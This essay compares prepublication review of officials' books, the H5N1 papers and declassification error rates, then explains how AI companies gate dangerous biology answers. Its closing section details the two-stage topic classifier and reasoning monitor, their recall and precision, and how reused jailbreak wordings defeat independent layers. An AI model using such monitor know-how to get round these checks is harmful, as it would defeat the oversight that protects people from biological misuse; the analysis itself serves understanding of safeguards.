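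Referral can leave an author unable to get information from the agency reviewing the manuscript. The historian Richard Immerman, who had worked at ODNI for two years, sent it a history of the CIA on 25 January 2013. *Edgar v. Coats* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland) sets out his account, which the court presumed true at that stage of the case. Nearly three months later he learned that ODNI had sent part of the book to the CIA. Several weeks after that he learned that the CIA was reading all of it, but he could not get any information about the review from the CIA. In July ODNI told him to make extensive cuts that the CIA had demanded. ODNI gave him no explanation, though he had cited public sources for all the information concerned, some of which the CIA had published itself.

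Immerman appealed within ODNI and won back a significant part of the text. In September he met two CIA reviewers, who agreed that some of the other cuts were unnecessary. He accepted the rest because he did not want to wait any longer. After ten months of review, he published the book with about 80% of the deleted material restored. His appeal worked fairly well, but it took time and persistence. Timothy Edgar, another former ODNI official, disagreed with some of the cuts to his own book but did not appeal, because he had already waited three months and wanted to stay on good terms with the people who would review his next one.

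Prominent authors may get faster reviews. The Intercept's *Widespread Censorship of Former Government Employees Violates the First Amendment, Lawsuit Says* reports that the CIA took a year to review the average book, according to a draft inspector general's report. Hillary Clinton's memoir took seven weeks, and former FBI director James Comey's took eight. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the State Department handled Clinton's book and a diplomat's memoir may contain fewer secrets than a spy's. But emails show senior officials pressed reviewers to hurry. The Freedom of the Press Foundation quotes a warning from the State Department's review staff that anyone slow to respond "may get a high-level Department official call".

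Reviewers also have a reason to cut too much. They may face an inquiry if they let a secret through, but an unnecessary cut rarely has consequences for them. The lawyer Kel McClanahan told Federal News Network, "There's no disincentive to over redact." He advised authors to avoid real names and to keep meticulous footnotes, which make the reviewer's job easier.

Other officials sometimes take the decision away from the reviewer. An experienced career official and a colleague spent hundreds of hours reviewing the manuscript of John Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump. She went through it line by line with Bolton until she was satisfied that it contained nothing classified. According to the Brennan Center's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* (2024), White House officials then told her not to issue a final decision. A political appointee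 with no experience of such work reviewed the manuscript again, apparently to delay a book that criticised the president.

### The challenge in Edgar v. Haines

In 2019 Edgar, Immerman and three other former officials sued the CIA, the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department. They argued that the agencies' whole system of review violated the Constitution, and did not ask the court to reverse particular cuts. The district court dismissed the case in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021.

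The appeals court relied on *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the agency's activities without submitting it for review, and the Supreme Court let the government take his profits. It held that his agreement to submit his writings was a reasonable way to protect national security secrets. Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, applied the same test of reasonableness to the four agencies. The former officials had signed their agreements voluntarily, so they had given up the right to object to review itself. Judge Niemeyer also compared the process to a funnel. Authors submit a wide range of writing that might contain secrets, and reviewers remove only the small part that does. On this view, the rules have to be broad to catch secrets that authors reveal by accident.

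The plaintiffs' lawyers answered these points in *Reply to Brief in Opposition for Petitioners* (Jaffer, Abdo and colleagues, 2022), which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They called the system a classic licensing scheme that lasts for life. They argued that the former officials could not have waived their objections, because the agreements did not describe the review process in any detail and the agencies kept changing their policies afterwards. They accepted that agencies need to read more than they cut, but not that they need to read everything. Under ODNI's rule, someone who had learned a few secrets about China's cyber capabilities in the 1990s would have had to submit an opinion piece about Russia's invasion of Ukraine for review.

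They also objected that no agency had a binding deadline. The appeals court had found no sign that the agencies were missing their own targets, such as the CIA's general target of 30 days. The lawyers pointed to CIA documents showing that the agency expected to spend more than a year reviewing a book. The CIA's regulation allowed extra time for long or complex work, so a year did not strictly violate the target, but this also meant that the target gave authors little assurance of a prompt review.

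The court's funnel argument is a persuasive reason to collect more manuscripts than reviewers will cut, but it does not justify making an author wait a year for an answer or removing material that the government has already published. The waiver argument is weaker still where an agency adopted a rule after the author had signed. But the former officials had challenged the entire system at once, and courts rarely strike down a whole system if much of it is lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 23 May 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*. Authors can still sue over particular cuts, but the Knight Institute, which helped to bring the case, notes that they rarely do. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and judges almost always defer to the agency.

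### New rules since 2024

Congress's intelligence committees had also asked for better rules, partly for security reasons. FAS's *Pre-Publication Review Must Be Timely & Fair, Says HPSCI* quotes the House committee's concern that unfair and slow reviews might be leading some people to opt out of the process, and that some had published classified information as a result. The committees wanted a common policy by October 2018, but ODNI did not issue it until July 2024.

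The directive, which ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* reproduces, narrows what authors must submit. It covers only work that a "fully-informed person" might reasonably think contains classified intelligence or derives from it. It also sets targets for each stage:

| Stage | Shorter work | Books and other long work |
|---|---|---|
| Referral to another agency | 10 business days | 15 days |
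| That agency's reply | 15 business days | 45 days |
| Whole review | 30 business days | 90 days |
| Decision on an appeal | 30 business days | 30 business days |

An agency must give the author a single written answer that marks which passages the author may publish, must change or must leave out. The agency must record its reasons, though the directive does not expressly require it to share them with the author. A different official must decide any appeal. The agency may not take administrative action against an author for publishing what it approved, but the Justice Department could still prosecute.

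The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, welcomed much of this but called the lack of firm deadlines "a fatal flaw". Agencies need only "strive" to meet the targets. If they miss a target, they must send the author updates, but the author still cannot publish. The directive also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

The phrase "fully-informed person" also caused problems. Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, law professors who had served in government, argued that no author could know what such a person would know. Some readers concluded that they had to submit everything. A 2025 ODNI memo rejected that reading. It lets authors skip review if they have a factual basis to believe that a reasonable, informed intelligence professional would not consider the material classified, for example because it only repeats what the government has officially acknowledged.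 They remain responsible if they are wrong.

In July 2026, ODNI still listed the directive among its current policies. That month, a dispute arose of the kind it was meant to reduce. Zachary Young, a former CIA officer, had won a defamation case against CNN and written a book about it. Fondacaro (2026), in *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book*, reports that the CIA refused permission and told him to delete the entire manuscript. Young alleges that the agency sent him contradictory letters and will not let him write about evidence that had already been televised. This is Young's side of the story, published in a partisan outlet that often attacks CNN, so it is weak evidence of how well the directive works in general. The main issue may be official acknowledgement, because the CIA tells authors to rely only on information that the government has released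 through official channels, which do not include a broadcast trial.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin submitted its to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. The government had created this board of outside experts after the Fink committee recommended one.

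In December 2011 the government announced the board's advice that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The board thought such a virus could cause a catastrophe if anyone released it, by accident or on purpose. It had no power to enforce its advice, but the editors agreed to hold the papers. *Science* wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them for public health. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

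Nobody found a workable way to share the details selectively. Somebody would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and then stop hundreds of recipients from passing the information on. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, the attendees, mostly flu specialists, concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing partial versions quickly.

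The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, and this time Fouchier and Kawaoka presented their work in person. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board gave several reasons for the change. The revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to cause harm. Knowing the mutations might help countries spot dangerous strains in birds, and cooperation against flu depended on sharing information freely. The government had also just adopted its 2012 policy on dual-use research, which called for earlier checks on such projects. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, whereas early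 accounts had suggested a virus both highly contagious and highly lethal.

Some of this was new evidence, which is a good reason for a board to change its mind. But the experiments were the same, and the biggest change was in the board's options. In December it could recommend publishing the conclusions and sharing the methods only with selected experts. By March that compromise had failed, so in practice the board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the papers indefinitely. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, later complained that the meeting's organisers had designed the agenda to produce a vote for publication. If he was right, the second decision deserves less weight, though the agenda alone would not easily explain the unanimous vote on Kawaoka's paper.

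The researchers had no formal right of appeal. They got a second hearing because their work was famous and the US government asked the board to reconsider. The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012.

### Freedman v. Maryland as a test

In 1962 a Baltimore theatre owner, Ronald Freedman, set out to challenge Maryland's film censors by showing a film without submitting it to them. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland* describes the film, *Revenge at Daybreak*, as an unobjectionable French drama about the Irish revolution. His quarrel was therefore with the procedure, since the censors would have had little reason to ban the film. When the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1965, it demanded three safeguards, which U.S. Reports lists:

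- **Burden of proof:** the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- **Time limit:** any ban before a court rules may only preserve the existing situation, and only for the shortest period that sound procedure allows.
- **Prompt court decision:** the procedure must guarantee a quick and final ruling by a judge.

Maryland's statute failed on all three. As the U.S. Supreme Court explained, an exhibitor whose film the censors rejected had to start a lawsuit and persuade the judges that the law protected the film. The ban stayed in force however long that took, and nothing in the statute ensured a quick decision. Three years later the Court ruled that an ordinance gave officials too long by allowing them 50 to 57 days before they went to a judge.

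Those rulings do not bind voluntary schemes or private AI companies, which can choose what notice and appeal to offer. The appeals court in *Edgar v. Haines* also judged former officials' agreements by the looser standard from *Snepp*. The safeguards are still a useful test of whether a procedure is fair to authors.

| Procedure | Burden on the reviewer? | Short time limit? | Prompt court decision? |
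|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cryptography scheme | Yes, in effect | No fixed limit, but authors need not wait | No, but authors need no permission |
| Former officials' manuscripts | No | Targets only | No; the author must sue |
| H5N1 papers | Unclear | No | No |

The cryptography scheme does best on the test, mainly because it was voluntary. The NSA had to persuade an author to change a paper, and the author could publish if the NSA failed or took too long. Davida's secrecy order fails every part of the test. It silenced him immediately, gave no reason, set no time limit and did not mention a judge.

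Review of former officials' manuscripts is the worst of the three. The 2024 directive requires an author who appeals to supply the sources and other material needed to show that the information is not classified, which puts the burden on the person who may not see the government's evidence. The target of 30 business days is about six weeks, close to the period that the Court rejected for films, and the target for books is longer. Some extra time is reasonable because a book takes longer to check than a film, but an unlimited extension is harder to defend. If the agency refuses, the author has to go to court, as film exhibitors in Maryland did.

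The H5N1 case is harder to classify because the board only gave advice. Fouchier and Kawaoka were legally free to try other journals, but they depended on public funding and the editors had agreed to wait, so the advice worked much like a ban for over three months. Nobody had to prove the danger to a judge, and the board had no deadline. A Dutch court upheld the export licence requirement in September 2013, too late to affect publication, since the paper had appeared more than a year earlier. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

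The Knight Institute has proposed changes that would bring the review of officials' manuscripts much closer to what *Freedman* requires. Agencies would have three days to review work under 1,500 words, 14 days for up to 10,000 words and 30 days for anything longer. An agency that missed the deadline could no longer punish the author for publishing without approval. If an author contested a cut, the agency would have to take the case to court itself, perhaps within five days when the subject was urgent.

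With a deadline on review, an overworked reviewer could run out of time and a real secret could get out. The government accepted some of this risk in Adleman's grant, under which his duty to wait for the reviewers lapsed after 60 days. A similar limit for books would require enough reviewers to meet it, so the Knight Institute asks Congress to fund them.

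## How often human reviewers are wrong

Measuring how often reviewers are wrong requires checking their decisions afterwards. The best evidence of this kind comes from checks on US officials who decide which old government documents the public may read. These documents have no outside author waiting for permission to publish, but the reviewers do much the same job as the CIA officers who read a former spy's manuscript. They can keep a harmless passage secret or release a harmful one, and different offices have checked for each kind of mistake.

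### Refusals that went to appeal

Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses both the request and an appeal, the requester can turn to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995. The requester can also turn to ISCAP if the agency hasn't answered the request within a year or the appeal within 180 days. According to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), the members are senior officials from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council, and the CIA joins them for cases about its own information. They decide by majority vote. An agency head who objects has 60 days to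 appeal to the President.

In its early years the panel usually sided with requesters. By September 1999 it had released additional material from 83% of the documents it had voted on, according to the first published results, *Highlights of Activities of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel*. These came from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system and provides the panel's staff. The share for the whole period since 1996 had fallen to 76% by the end of 2002. ISCAP's *Highlights of Activities of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* attributes the fall to agencies releasing more before a case reached the panel. The share was down to 64% by about 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, but had risen to 75% by 2019.

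All of these percentages go back to 1996, so they blur any change. Subtracting each total from the next gives separate periods:

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency fully upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 to September 1999 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| October 1999 to December 2002 | 204 | 11% | 59% | 30% |
| 2003 to about 2012 | 840 | 22% | 37% | 41% |
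| About 2012 to 2019 | 1,973 | 36% | 45% | 19% |

The panel's explanation fits the first three rows. In the fourth, the panel upheld agencies only about half as often as in the third.

Results for single years vary even more. The panel fully upheld the agencies in 7% of documents in fiscal 2017, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President*. The share rose to 23% the next year and 47% (41 of 88) in fiscal 2019. In fiscal 2024 it was 21% (7 of 33), according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

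The differences from year to year are more likely to come from the mix of cases than from agencies' reviewers, who can't have changed that much. One appeal can contain many documents. In fiscal 2024, 18 of the 33 documents came from a single appeal about military intelligence on Iraq. Results also depend on who is asking, and for what. Between 2015 and 2019, the panel released additional text from 93% of the documents requested by the historian Peter Pesavento, but from only 69% of those requested by another historian, William Burr.

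### Why appeals are a poor sample

Requesters ask for documents that interest them rather than a random sample, and they tend to persist when they have reason to think the agency is wrong, for example because part of the story is already public. Few people persist long enough to get a decision. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) reports that three researchers had filed 820 of the 1,195 appeals pending in 2024, and that the process is too slow for most journalists. The panel's staff then choose which appeals to take first, favouring old cases, first-time appellants and issues that the panel has not yet considered.

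Requesters who choose weak refusals to appeal raise the share that the panel overturns, while agencies that give way early in easy cases lower it. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so there is no way to correct for them.

Many appeals do not involve a refusal. More than half of the cases waiting in August 2026 were there because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). When the panel releases a document in such a case, it makes up for a delay rather than correcting anyone's judgment.

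Most of the documents are also more than 25 years old, and the government needs a stronger reason to keep those secret. An official could have been right to classify a telegram in 1963, and the panel could still be right to release it decades later. The panel's figures are therefore weak evidence of how often officials are wrong when they first mark a document secret.

The delays are a serious fault in themselves. At the end of fiscal 2019, 1,286 appeals were waiting, up from 221 nine years earlier. The panel had decided 24 that year, a pace at which it would need almost 54 years to finish, even with no new appeals. The staff asked requesters whether they were still interested, and none wanted to withdraw. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided only 14 appeals and about 1,200 were waiting, although the staff also closed 44 that were ineligible or that the requester had dropped. Appeal 2008-026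 produced its 38 documents on 31 August 2026, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*.

Agencies have also been slow to learn from the panel. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised the panel's fairness but found no appreciable effect on some agencies' habits. LLRX complained that agencies did not treat the panel's decisions as guidance, so requesters had to argue the same points again. Procedures that ISOO issued in August 2026 require agencies to confirm after a ruling that they have updated their classification guidance. The panel can also send a case back to an agency that never answered it.

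### The 2006 audit

ISOO took something closer to a proper sample in 2006, after a row about agencies withdrawing public records. From 1999 onwards, agencies had re-reviewed records already on open shelves at the National Archives and presidential libraries and had withdrawn thousands of them, saying that earlier reviewers had released secrets by mistake. They did much of this under secret agreements with the Archives.

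Matthew Aid, a historian of intelligence, uncovered the programme when he asked for some of the boxes in late 2005. *Declassification in Reverse* (Aid, 2006) gave 15 examples of withdrawn documents, eight of which the government had already published or put in a public database. Another example was a 1950 intelligence estimate that Chinese intervention in the Korean War was "not probable" that year. Chinese forces crossed the border 12 days later. The estimate was embarrassing, but historians had written about it for decades.

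ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records. The auditors examined 1,353 of them, using the rules for classification and whatever agency guides they could get. They judged a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the record clearly still qualified as secret. They called it inappropriate if nothing in the record qualified, or if the agency had broken the procedure for making a released record secret again. Doubtful cases were "questionable". Overall, 64% were appropriate, 24% inappropriate and 12% questionable, but the results differed greatly between groups:

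| Agency and records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, various files | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| National Archives, Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, documents that had appeared online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency, Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

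The overall figure of 24% is misleading as an estimate for all withdrawals. The auditors sampled about as many records from the CIA's State Department files as from the Air Force's much larger group. They included all 134 of the emergency agency's records and counted every one as wrong, because the rules at the time banned making released records secret again, whatever they contained. Weighting each group by the number of records withdrawn gives about 12% clearly wrong and 17% questionable. These figures are still approximate, because many boxes were missing and the auditors sometimes took the next one on the shelf, and because they did not sample some of the smaller groups at all.

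The auditors' test was also lenient, because a single secret detail was enough to justify withdrawing a whole record. In the CIA's online group, about 45% of the records that passed did so only because they named a CIA official. Some of the clear mistakes were deliberate. The CIA admitted that it had withdrawn wholly unclassified records from the State Department files to disguise which ones contained secrets. It initially proposed to release about a third of the first group of records it identified there, but then withheld that whole group and roughly as many unclassified records.

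The auditors found that 98% of their sample of records withdrawn by the Kennedy Library still qualified as secret. Yet library staff had sent withdrawn records to other agencies for a decision, and in one project those agencies had ruled on 269 records and found that 156 were unclassified or could be released in full, which is 19% of everything the library had withdrawn. The most likely explanation is that the auditors asked whether a record could stay secret, whereas the agencies decided whether it should. ISOO itself criticised agencies for often considering only the first question. The error rate measured for reviewers can therefore depend heavily on which question the checker asks.

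The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) goes too far in treating the audit's results as a snapshot of classification across the government. The sample contained only records that somebody had already released and somebody else had then picked out as suspicious, so it was very different from the documents that officials ordinarily classify.

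### Secrets that reviewers released

The audit is also evidence of the opposite mistake, since nearly two-thirds of the sampled records had been open to the public while they still contained secrets. Some errors came from ambiguous letters that officials had marked on slips of paper in the State Department files. "D" meant "deny" to some officials and "declassified" to others, while "R" could mean "release" or "refer" (send to another agency first). As a result, the Archives released some records that officials had meant to withhold, and withheld some that they had meant to release.

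The Energy Department has looked for this kind of mistake on a much larger scale. Under a 1998 law, it re-reads records that other agencies have opened to the public and reports any nuclear secrets it finds to Congress. It looks for Restricted Data and for a related category that mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where the armed forces stored them and how many they had. Results from three batches appear in the department's fourth (2001), twenty-second (2006) and twenty-fifth (2007) *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data*.

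| Date of report | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Rate per million pages | Documents with faulty markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | About 28 million | 60 | 2 | 9 of 20 |
| August 2006 | 465,760 | 736 | 1,580 | 24 of 116 |
| May 2007 | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 296 | 307 of 515 |

The 2006 rate is more than 700 times the 2001 rate, but we can't tell from this whether reviewers got worse, because none of the three reports explains how the department chose the batch. In 2001 it was planning surveys to find the files most likely to contain nuclear secrets. If it then read those files first, the later rates would be higher even if the original reviewers had been equally careful with every file.

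The Energy Department may also have read some batches more closely than others. In the separate programme that Aid uncovered, staff "surveyed" 43.4 million pages, which meant sampling boxes to see whether they needed a full check, and read only 6.1 million page by page. The department reported only that it "examined" its pages. If it only surveyed most of the 28 million, it could have missed many secrets.

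For the same reasons, the figures cannot support the department's claim in both later reports that training was reducing the rate of improper releases. The claim may be true, but testing it would require comparable files from before and after the training.

By early 2006 the department had reviewed more than 35 million pages, by ISOO's count, and had removed 5,508 for nuclear secrets, by Aid's count. That gives a rough overall rate of at most 157 pages per million, or about one in 6,400. The true rate was probably higher, because the department's own readers presumably missed some secrets too.

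The mistakes came in clusters. One congressional committee transcript, on the design and operation of gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, accounted for 20 of the 60 pages in the 2001 batch. In the 2007 batch, most of the documents had faulty markings, and in one set of State Department files all 36 did. A reviewer who relies on the stamp at the top of a page will repeat the mistake if that stamp is wrong or missing.

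These mistakes are rare, but they can still do harm. The department points out that early weapon designs are often simpler than modern ones, so a country or group building its first bomb would find them the easiest to use. A single document on centrifuges could do more damage than hundreds of pages listing where the army kept its warheads in 1960.

### One document, several verdicts

Reviewers also disagree with each other. The National Security Archive (2019), a private research group at George Washington University, published documents that officials had censored differently on different occasions. One is a US government memo on whether the mass killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide. The group has a complete copy released in 2001. In 2003, a State Department reviewer cut the final paragraph, citing national security. In 2007, another State Department reviewer restored that paragraph but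 cut a passage on the first page as a privileged internal discussion. In 2012, the Clinton Presidential Library restored the first-page passage and cut the final paragraph, again citing national security.

Decisions can differ even when the reviewer stays the same. One official on the National Security Council staff reviewed the same White House message twice within weeks. Each time, he marked the passages he cut as Secret, meaning he expected their release to do serious damage.

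Some differences over time are reasonable. The Air Force revised its guide several times while it was withdrawing records, and each version allowed more to be released, so a withdrawal that the auditors called wrong might have followed the guide in force at the time. But the revisions cannot explain why later reviewers were sometimes stricter, since secrets normally become less dangerous with age. The Defense Intelligence Agency's profile of the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet was released in full in 1999, but in 2003 censors removed, among other things, his fondness for pisco sours. In 2009 the Defense Department blacked out the location of American missiles in a letter that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent during the Cuban missile crisis. The State Department had published the whole letter in 1996, so the redaction could not keep the location secret.

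The National Security Archive chose these examples because they were striking, so they do not show how often reviewers disagree. To find out, an agency could give the same documents to two reviewers who do not know each other's decisions and count the differences. The appeals panel does not do this, because its members know what the agency decided.

Disagreement between reviewers also creates a problem for software that learns from their decisions. The State Department has begun to use AI to help review old diplomatic cables, which are too numerous for people to read. The programme had covered 450,000 cables by June 2024, according to ISOO's report for that year, which gives no error rate. Even a published accuracy figure could mislead if it measured how often the software agreed with officials. Software that cut the last paragraph of the Rwanda memo would match the 2003 decision but not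 the 2007 one. When software and an official disagree, either could be mistaken, and software that always agreed with officials would repeat their mistakes.

### The missing denominators

The audit gives a usable estimate of one rate, the share of withdrawals that were wrong. Clear mistakes made up 12% to 24% of withdrawals, or 29% to 36% if all the questionable cases were mistakes too. The share that were right, between 64% and 88%, corresponds to a filter's precision. These figures apply only to re-reviews of old records that someone already suspected.

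Nobody measured the false-positive rate, the share of all harmless material that reviewers withhold, but we can guess at it from Aid's figures. Reviewers read 6.1 million pages one by one and withdrew about 55,500. If a quarter of those withdrawals were wrong, reviewers wrongly withheld about 14,000 pages, or 0.2% of what they read. ISOO counted more than twice as many withdrawn records as Aid did, so the share could be higher, though probably still below 1%. When real secrets are rare, a large share of what reviewers withhold can be harmless even if the false-positive rate is low, and the same is true of AI filters.

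The false-negative rate, the share of secrets that reviewers let through, is unknown. The Energy Department's figures include the number of secret pages released, but not the number the original reviewers caught. In the files behind its 2001 report, the department found 60 secret pages that reviewers had missed. That is half of the secret pages if the reviewers caught 60 others, but only about one in a thousand if they caught 60,000.

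More counts like these would not show what the right decision was, because each check measures how far one group of officials agrees with another, not whether releasing a document would have caused damage. The panel's members mostly come from the agencies whose decisions they judge, the auditors relied partly on those agencies' own guides, and the Energy Department applied its own rules to other departments' releases.

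Regular random checks of new decisions would still be much better than relying on appeals and scandals to reveal errors. ISOO's inspectors already try to read about 1% of the classified documents that an agency reports having produced from existing secrets. In fiscal 2024 they read 161 documents at five agencies and found errors or discrepancies in 34%. The inspectors check whether documents are over- or under-classified, but the published total combines all kinds of faults, and the examples given are clerical, such as a missing list of sources. Publishing a separate count of over- and under-classified documents would give the first direct estimate of how often officials choose the wrong level of secrecy, at least at the agencies inspected.

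## How AI companies gate answers on dangerous topics

Like the officials who reviewed books and research papers, AI companies have to decide which subjects are dangerous and what to offer someone they turn away. They have to make nearly all of these decisions before anyone asks a question, because software applies the rules within seconds. Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from system cards, the documents that a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The companies write the cards themselves and leave out details that would help an attacker.

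### One question about flu vaccines

Suppose a student asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, why people need a new flu vaccine every year but not a new measles vaccine. Any immunology textbook has the answer, but the question still has to pass through a gate, most of which OpenAI built long before the student asked.

The gate starts with written rules. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers an AI agent that browses the web and runs code, sorts risky biology into three main categories:

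- **Biological weaponization:** help that experts associate with real weapons work and that is unlikely to have a legitimate use.
- **High-risk dual-use biology:** help that would make a real difference to someone designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or releasing a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine or a drug.
- **Low-risk dual-use biology:** general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work or obtain materials.

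The student's question is low-risk. OpenAI drew up the categories by working with biosecurity experts on how somebody might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus. They looked for steps that an attacker could not skip and where AI would help most. The rules therefore depend on the kind of help a user wants, and there is no published list of organisms, which makes the rules broad. Even in the ordinary version of the hypothetical vaccine study described earlier, detailed help with growing the bacterium could well count as high-risk.

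OpenAI then turns the rules into training examples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some of these come from real traffic, and others are synthetic or partly synthetic examples based on threat scenarios. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a similar method for its "constitutional" classifiers. It wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately from training the chatbot to refuse, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

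When the student sends the question, a fast classifier labels it as biology and passes the exchange to a slower model for a second check. That model rates the answer low-risk, and the student sees it. The checks cover the user's messages, results from outside tools, and the final answer.

Suppose the student joins a virology laboratory and asks why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI gives this kind of troubleshooting as an example of what it restricts for ordinary users of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. The chatbot might explain the principles but leave out practical detail. If it writes a detailed answer anyway, the second check can block it. A company can also hand the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.

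If the student keeps making requests of this kind, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter filtering, suggest applying for verified access, or suspend or ban the student. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might also report extreme cases to the police. With stricter filtering, two people can ask GPT-6 Astra the same question and get different answers because of what they asked before. The law in 1662 did not set separate rules for each printer, though a bad reputation might have hurt a printer then too.

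OpenAI relies on account checks because it expects an attacker to need the model's help for weeks or months. Suppose a gate catches 80% of harmful exchanges. If its mistakes were independent, an attacker who needed five harmful answers would get all five undetected only about 0.03% of the time (0.2^5). But the mistakes are not independent, because an attacker can reuse a wording that works. This is why companies worry so much about universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on many forbidden requests.

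A company also decides which models need a strict gate. OpenAI turned on its strongest biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent because it thought the agent might give a novice meaningful help towards severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence of this and described the decision as a precaution. It did not put its smaller o4-mini model in the same risk class. Human reviewers of manuscripts had no real equivalent to this decision, because a manuscript's danger does not depend on who reviews it.

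### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

Like the Anthropic system described earlier, OpenAI's monitor checks all traffic with a topic classifier that uses little compute, and runs a more compute-intensive check only on what the classifier flags. The classifier only has to recognise biology. The second check uses a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through the exchange and compares the answer with the written categories.

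OpenAI tested the two checks separately in July 2025:

| Check | What it had to find | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology of any kind | Examples representing ordinary traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help or practical dual-use help | Deliberately difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The topic classifier's low precision matters little to users because its false positives only lead to a second check. About a quarter of what it passed on was not about biology. A mistake by the reasoning monitor, which does the second check, can block an answer. OpenAI said it had accepted lower precision to get high recall, and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

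A harmful answer has to fail both checks before the monitor blocks it, so the system's recall is the product of the two rates. Taken at face value, the figures give

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

or about 80%. The topic classifier would miss 4 harmful answers in every 100, and the reasoning monitor would miss about 16 of the remaining 96. No improvement to the reasoning monitor could recover those 4, because it would never see them.

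But OpenAI used different test material for each check, so the 80% doesn't measure the whole system. The topic classifier recognised 96% of all biology in its test, most of it presumably harmless. Its recall could be higher for a blunt question about anthrax and lower for a request disguised as cookery. The labels for that test were also synthetic, so the 96% partly measures agreement with the software that produced them. Biology experts labelled the reasoning monitor's examples by hand, but OpenAI had filled that test with borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor would probably do better on ordinary harmful requests.

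The chatbot's own training is another layer. Red-teamers (testers who try to break the safeguards) with relevant doctorates wrote difficult prompts, and the chatbot responded safely to 87.9% of them without help from the monitor. If the monitor caught 80% of the remaining 12.1%, unsafe answers would reach the user for about 2.4% of the prompts. But a trick that fools the chatbot may also fool the monitor. If it always did, the figure would stay at 12.1%. The layers clearly help, but we can't tell how much without testing the whole system.

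In 2025 OpenAI also acknowledged that users might briefly see forbidden material in the agent's visible working before the system blocked the final answer. The company's newer design can address this problem in higher-risk uses. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful text is coming, the system stops showing new text until another check finishes, then resumes or blocks the answer.

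GPT-6 Astra also has more than one topic classifier, and the system sends an exchange to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. Requiring only one flag raises recall but sends more harmless exchanges to the monitor. Two classifiers that each missed 4% of biology exchanges would together miss 0.16% if their mistakes were independent. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning monitor performed about as well in offline tests as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier model.

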